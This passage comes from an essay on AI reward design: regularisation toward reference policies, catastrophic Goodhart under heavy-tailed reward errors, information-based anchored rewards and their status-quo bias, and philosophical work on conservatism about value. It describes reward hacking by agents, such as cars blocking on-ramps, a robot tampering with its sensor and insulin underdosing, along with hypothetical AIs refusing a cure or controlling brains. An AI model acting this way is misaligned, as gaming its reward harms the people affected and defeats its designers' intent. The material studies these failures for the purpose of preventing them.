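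Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, considered two ways for such a penalty to compare an agent with a reference policy. The usual method compares the actions the two would choose in the same situation. The alternative compares how often each ends up in each state. These methods can give very different answers when small changes accumulate. In a simulation of patients with diabetes, an agent whose reward emphasised the cost of insulin could give slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time. Its actions would look almost normal while the patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

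They also tested three other environments. In a traffic simulation, self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed on the road, which usually goes with short journeys. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the drivers behind them never reached their destinations. In a pandemic simulation, the agent set lockdown rules under a reward that left out their political cost. The last environment was a small grid in which a robot earns reward for watering tomatoes, but also for standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. This is a simple case of the sensor tampering that threatens an anchored reward.

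In all of these, the flawed reward correlates with the true one as long as the agent behaves like the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (measured gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where r is that correlation, and both gains are improvements over the reference policy in standard deviations. The quantity χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the agent's visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 4. The square root is then 1.2, so an agent whose measured reward rises by 2 must have improved the true reward by at least 1. The guarantee disappears if the agent does anything that the reference policy never does.

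Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier example of an AI that always does what the safe policy does one time in a thousand, the KL penalty was about ten bits, while the chi-squared divergence would be 999.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using chi-squared penalties. Higher is better, so −1.15 beats −2.28.

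| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Flawed reward, no anchor | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Anchored to its actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Anchored to its states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Anchored to both | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

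Every agent without an anchor did much worse than the reference policy. Anchoring both states and actions beat anchoring actions alone in all four environments. Anchoring only states is the most relevant here, because a reward computed from o and p also ignores how the agent acts. State-only anchoring did best in the pandemic environment, but in traffic it was hardly better than the reference policy and clearly worse than anchoring actions. With a KL penalty on states, the median traffic score was a good −1.34, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone very badly.

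The fifth test trained a chatbot on a small reward model and judged it with a larger one. States and actions are equivalent in that setting, so only the type of divergence mattered. The chatbot scored 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no anchor.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each one at the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer relying on a flawed reward couldn't choose the strength this way, because they couldn't measure the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues also found that anchoring states, or states and actions, worked over a wider range of strengths than anchoring actions alone, which helps a designer who has to guess.

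I would also be careful about treating these results as support for a reference state. The anchor in these experiments is everything a reasonable driver's or doctor's policy tends to bring about over time, so ordinary changes count as normal. A description of the world on one morning doesn't show which changes are ordinary. The results are better evidence for comparing the world with what a trusted policy would have brought about, which is closer to the inaction baseline.

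### Rare and enormous errors

Even a good reference policy may not help if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that an agent can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proof applies when the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, so extreme values become rare only slowly. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. The reference policy then scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ attempts. An agent that copies this policy but raises that chance to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to its average. The KL divergence is only about 0.0004 bits, because the agent behaves like the reference policy nearly all the time. If the extreme scores come from errors in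 the reward, the agent gains these points without doing anything more useful than the reference policy does.

Kwa and colleagues note that this weakness also affects KL penalties on visited states. A chi-squared penalty would stop the agent in this example, because the divergence would be about 100 million. But if the chance of a score above t fell only as 1/t^1.5, the agent could aim for ever larger and rarer scores, keeping its extra 10 points while even the chi-squared divergence shrank towards zero. The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues doesn't cover that case, because the scores have no finite standard deviation.

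With light tails, as in a normal distribution, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the errors are also independent of the true value, the agent can make real progress. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for chatbots on tens of thousands of random or generated texts and mostly found light tails, though one set of results was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points while requiring more than 13 nats of KL divergence. The failure has been proven possible, but these models showed little sign of it. Kwa and colleagues add that training may not lead an agent to such a policy even when one exists, and that capping the reward prevents the problem.

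Shared information can't exceed K(o), but conditional complexity is limited only by the size of the description of the world. If that description has a trillion bits, an agent that fills the world with noise earns about a trillion points. Suppose the reference policy would do this by accident with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. An agent could raise the probability to one in 100 million and gain about 10,000 points on average, with a KL divergence of less than a millionth of a bit.

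## Status-quo bias and the loss of growth

The ceiling on shared information protects the reward from rare, enormous errors, but the agent starts at that ceiling. So the agent's score may not improve when people wipe out a disease or build a better city.

### What ordinary change costs

Suppose a patient already has a tumour when somebody switches the AI on. The tumour carries 10,000 mutations that the patient's healthy cells lack, and recording where they are and what each one changed takes about 210,000 bits. If the AI destroys the tumour without keeping a record, it loses about 210,000 points and earns nothing for the patient's recovery. In the short story about an AI that may not lose a single bit, people expect the AI to cure cancer, but it refuses because cancerous cells carry valuable information about mutations.

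The AI in the story overlooks an easier option, which is to sequence the tumour, store the sequence and then cure the patient. The patient's death would probably destroy far more information than the tumour contains. The archive loophole is dangerous for forests and people, but it also allows an agent like this to practise medicine. If the designer closes the loophole by giving credit only for living cells, the living tumour earns credit too. A rule could cover trees and leave out tumours, but somebody would have to decide which of them deserves protection.

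The protection also depends on an arbitrary date. A tumour that appears the day after the AI starts isn't part of o, so the agent can destroy it without penalty.

The reward gives the same protection to harm that people did on purpose. If an army has buried 1,000 mines in a field of a million square metres, describing their positions takes about 11,400 bits. The agent loses 11,400 points for clearing the field unless somebody keeps a map, while a safe lawn of the same size contains hardly any information to lose.

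Evolution lowers the score in a similar way. If ten letters change in a stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long, it takes about 94 bits to list which letters changed and what they used to be, so that the old version can be restored. The loss is the same whether the changes helped the species survive a drought or brought it closer to extinction. If the species splits into three populations and different letters change in each, taking the most common letter at each position recovers the original almost perfectly. The agent therefore has some reason to welcome diversity, but only as a backup, and frozen eggs from the original population would be a better backup.

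Korecki (2024), in *Biospheric AI*, instead defines harm to a living system as a significant reduction in its "future possibilities of becoming", or more simply in the number of living beings it can support. For Korecki, death does not necessarily harm the biosphere, because it is part of the biosphere's cycles. By this definition, a species that adapts has lost nothing, and frozen eggs can't replace a habitat. The definition suits living things much better than a fixed anchor does, but nobody knows how to compute possibilities of becoming, and microbes would dominate a simple count of living beings.

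If residents replace a district that has no sewers, the agent loses points, just as it would if a flood destroyed the district. The new houses earn no points, so the agent has no reason to maintain them. A new song earns no points either, unless it quotes an old melody whose score has since disappeared. The agent would then have a reason to preserve that song, but not an original one by the same composer.

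### Paying a little for novelty

A designer who wants to encourage growth could add some credit for new information:

a · I(o:p) + b · K(p|o)

Equal weights reproduce the absolute complexity reward. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, a surviving bit counts as much as ten new ones, and the 1,000-bit world from the first section scores as follows.

| Present state | Shared | New | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
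| Untouched | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Forest kept, 100 bits of natural growth | 400 | 100 | 410 |
| Forest kept, ground filled with noise | 400 | 600 | 460 |
| All noise | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Levelled: all blank ground | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two worlds without a forest come last, as they should, but the forest surrounded by noise beats the forest with natural growth. Changing the weights doesn't fix this, because both worlds keep the same 400 old bits. Any positive b therefore favours the one with more new bits, and noise is the easiest way to add them.

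The forest is safe here only because the world is so small. Clearing it loses the agent 400 points, and the cleared land has room for only 400 new bits, worth 40 points. In a larger world, clearing the forest increases the agent's reward if it lets the agent write more than 4,000 extra bits elsewhere, for instance by burning the wood to power a machine that records coin tosses.

A real tree contains much more information, but it also contains a lot of energy. A tonne of dry wood releases about 16 billion joules when it burns. If the machine needs a billionth of a joule per bit, it can use that energy to record 1.6 × 10¹⁹ coin tosses. If describing the tree takes a trillion bits, the tree is safe only when b is less than about one sixteen-millionth of a. At that weight, credit for novelty gives the agent almost no reason to help anything grow.

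Allowing renewal requires the opposite adjustment. Suppose the residents' old district takes 100,000 bits to describe and the new one takes 150,000. With b = 0.1, rebuilding loses 100,000 points and gains 15,000, so the agent has a reason to stop it. For rebuilding to break even, b would have to be two thirds, but then the agent would gain by clearing the 400-bit forest whenever that allowed more than 600 random bits. If the new district were only as complex as the old one, b would have to equal a, which would bring back the absolute reward.

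The designer could cap the credit for novelty. If only the first 100 new bits count, the agent can earn at most ten extra points and will never give up more than ten old bits to get them. This makes the novelty term fairly harmless, but the agent can reach the cap by tossing a coin 100 times, and after that it has no reason to favor growth.

A structural measure of novelty, such as sophistication or epiplexity, would only make the agent switch from producing noise to producing artificial patterns. Suppose, for illustration, that the measure assigns zero bits to noise, five to natural growth and 300 to an elaborate cellular automaton on the blank ground. With b = 0.1, the three worlds score 400, 400.5 and 430. Structure can also be harmful, so the agent could earn credit for a new virus if it worked in a sufficiently new way.

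Counting gains by structure also makes renewal harder. If an old district were rebuilt, the agent would lose points for every forgotten detail of the old buildings but gain points only for new principles of building. Counting only structure for both losses and gains would remove this imbalance, but it would again treat one person's life as an accidental detail.

### Aiming at a better world

The anchor could instead describe a world that people would prefer. A forum post written after a conversation with Krakovna distinguishes low impact from low side effects partly on this basis. Both approaches could measure distance from a baseline by adding up weighted changes in a huge number of variables, such as stock prices, air pressure and the odds of films winning Oscars.

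An AI designed for low side effects and a low-impact AI need different weights. Suppose Venus warms by one degree while an AI works on a cure for cancer. People would gladly accept that for the cure, so an AI designed for low side effects should give it little weight. For a low-impact AI it is a disaster, because only an immensely powerful system could affect something so large and distant, and the change means that containment has failed. A reward measured in bits would be poor at detecting this failure, because if the record contains a map of temperatures on Venus, a short program can subtract one degree everywhere and almost no information is lost.

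Low impact and low side effects also use different baselines. A low-impact AI can reach its baseline by doing nothing. The baseline for low side effects might be a world with no cancer and no terrible side effects, which is harder to specify and which the AI may be unable to reach. If it can't, it has to trade off different ways of falling short. In the post's example, the AI takes control of everybody's brain, accepts a small penalty for the metal in their heads, and directs their behaviour so that everything else stays close to the baseline.

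Using a better world as the anchor for shared information causes a further problem. Let w be the starting world o with every tumour removed. If a short program can delete the tumours from a description of o, then o already contains nearly all the information in w, and I(w:p) is close to its maximum before the agent has cured anybody. The agent no longer loses points for curing people, which is an improvement, but it doesn't gain any either. If w contains new hospitals, the agent can earn the reward by storing their blueprints instead of building them.

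### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers who had reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the reliable one. Two anchored agents would disagree in the same way if one started running before a city was rebuilt and the other started afterwards.

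Bostrom and Ord name loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, as one source of status-quo bias. In the mixed reward, the ratio of a to b sets how strong this tendency is. A ratio of ten is already high, and a pure reward for shared information gives gains no weight.

Under Bostrom and Ord's test, people who think that changing a quantity in one direction would make things worse overall should also consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think that would be worse too, they need to explain why the present value happens to be the best one nearby. Most values of a continuous quantity are not local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to opponents of raising human intelligence, most of whom would presumably also oppose lowering it.

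An anchored reward fails the test for every feature that the designer records, because the starting world gets the top score on each one. But because the reward counts bits, its status quo bias is an odd one that protects the pattern of differences between people. If the record contains everyone's intelligence score, raising or lowering all the scores by ten points reduces the reward very little, because a short program can undo the change. Halving all incomes would also reduce it very little if the record were precise enough, but making them equal would destroy the information about who used to be rich. For a million people spread evenly over 1,000 income bands, that loss is about ten million bits.

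Bostrom and Ord discuss several legitimate ways to meet the challenge. Evolution may have optimised some quantities, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, although it selects for reproduction rather than happiness, and often did so in an environment that no longer exists. The cost of switching may outweigh the benefit, as it might for the United States in adopting the metric system. Some people hold that morality concerns only those who will exist anyway, a view that gives no general reason to create better-off people.

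The remaining defence, risk, is the most useful one for an anchor. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit, and they don't think it does for human enhancement. It may well do for a powerful AI with untested goals, since most ways such a system could rearrange the world would leave no room for people. But this is a reason to restrict changes that the AI makes, not to penalise residents who want sewers.

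Their **double reversal test** adds a scenario in which a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and a permanent gene therapy raises everyone's intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its old level. Hardly anybody would poison the water to prevent this. If so, Bostrom and Ord argue, there is a strong initial case that the therapy would have been good even without the chemical.

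In the story, "status quo" can mean the present value of a quantity or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which correspond roughly to the starting-state and inaction baselines. Suppose an AI can provide the therapy and loses points for any departure from the baseline level of intelligence. With the starting-state baseline, it provides the therapy and later poisons the water. With the inaction baseline, a world where it never acted, it has a reason to withhold the therapy, or to undo it later if it provides it anyway. With the stepwise baseline, it loses points once for providing the therapy and then leaves people alone. Of these baselines, the stepwise one comes closest to what Bostrom and Ord recommend.

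### Conservatism about valuable things

Some philosophers think a preference for what already exists can be reasonable. G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and not only for how much value it contains. Cohen also suggests, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given.

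The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that includes Cohen's essay, expresses it as a rule that y should replace x only if

y − x > Δ(x)

where x and y stand for the values of the two things and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x gets as an existing particular. If a painting has a value of 10 and an extra weight of 3, only something worth more than 13 should replace it. Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste" because it means giving up some value.

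Cohen's objection to replacing valuable things also applies to archiving them, so it supports an anchor less than it seems to. He didn't want people to regard a thing as a mere container for its value, and a reward for shared information makes everything a mere container for bits.

As Bader explains, Cohen's view applies to whatever will exist regardless of the choice at hand, including future things, and it gives no reason to regret a replacement that would have happened anyway. This makes it much closer to the inaction baseline than to a snapshot of the first day. Cohen's view gives no special reason to save sushi that somebody was always going to eat, and it can cover a child whose birth doesn't depend on the AI.

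Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational if Cohen's principle is right. An opponent of raising human intelligence could answer the reversal test by saying that a change in either direction would damage valuable existing ways of life. Nebel thinks this only partly defends the opponent's position, because the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the damage.

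His example of Job shows why replacing something may not make up for losing it. God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more, but Job still has reason to wish the first ones had lived. An agent rewarded for shared information would also give no credit for the new children, but it would be satisfied with a sufficiently detailed record of the dead ones.

Nebel doesn't think that existence alone is a reason to keep something. He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no accidents and no costs, and he doesn't think driving on the left is worth keeping just because it is the custom. He also thinks conservatism gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, although good and bad things often come together, as slavery and the pyramids did in ancient Egypt. He believes that ending the harm usually matters more, even if people then have reason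 to regret what is lost. An anchor that counts bits can't reflect this judgement, because it measures a record of who owned whom in the same units as a carving.

A designer might reverse the sign for bad things, to give the agent an extra incentive to remove those that already exist. Bader shows that this can lead the agent to replace bad things with worse ones. Suppose something has a value of −10 but counts as −13 because it exists. Replacing it with something worth −12 then looks like an improvement. Once the replacement exists, it counts as −15, so something worth −14 looks better. After 45 such replacements, the value has fallen from −10 to −100. A fixed anchor would stop the decline after one step, because the replacement was never part of o.

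Philosophers also dispute how much Cohen's examples prove. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that people who want to maximise value can explain many of them by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) finds that Cohen's cases don't favour his thesis over standard views, but offers another that does, at least for readers who share his attitude. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) holds that only one kind of value gives a reason to conserve things, and that this reason has nothing to do with favouring the status quo. On any of these accounts, somebody has to identify what is valuable before an AI can preserve it.

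Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to conserve on attachment, which is easier to observe. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, even things of fairly neutral value, and breaking an attachment hurts. That gives a reason to favour things somebody is attached to over things nobody is attached to. A designer could apply this by asking people what they would miss, which would exclude most of the minefields but also any beetle that nobody has noticed yet.
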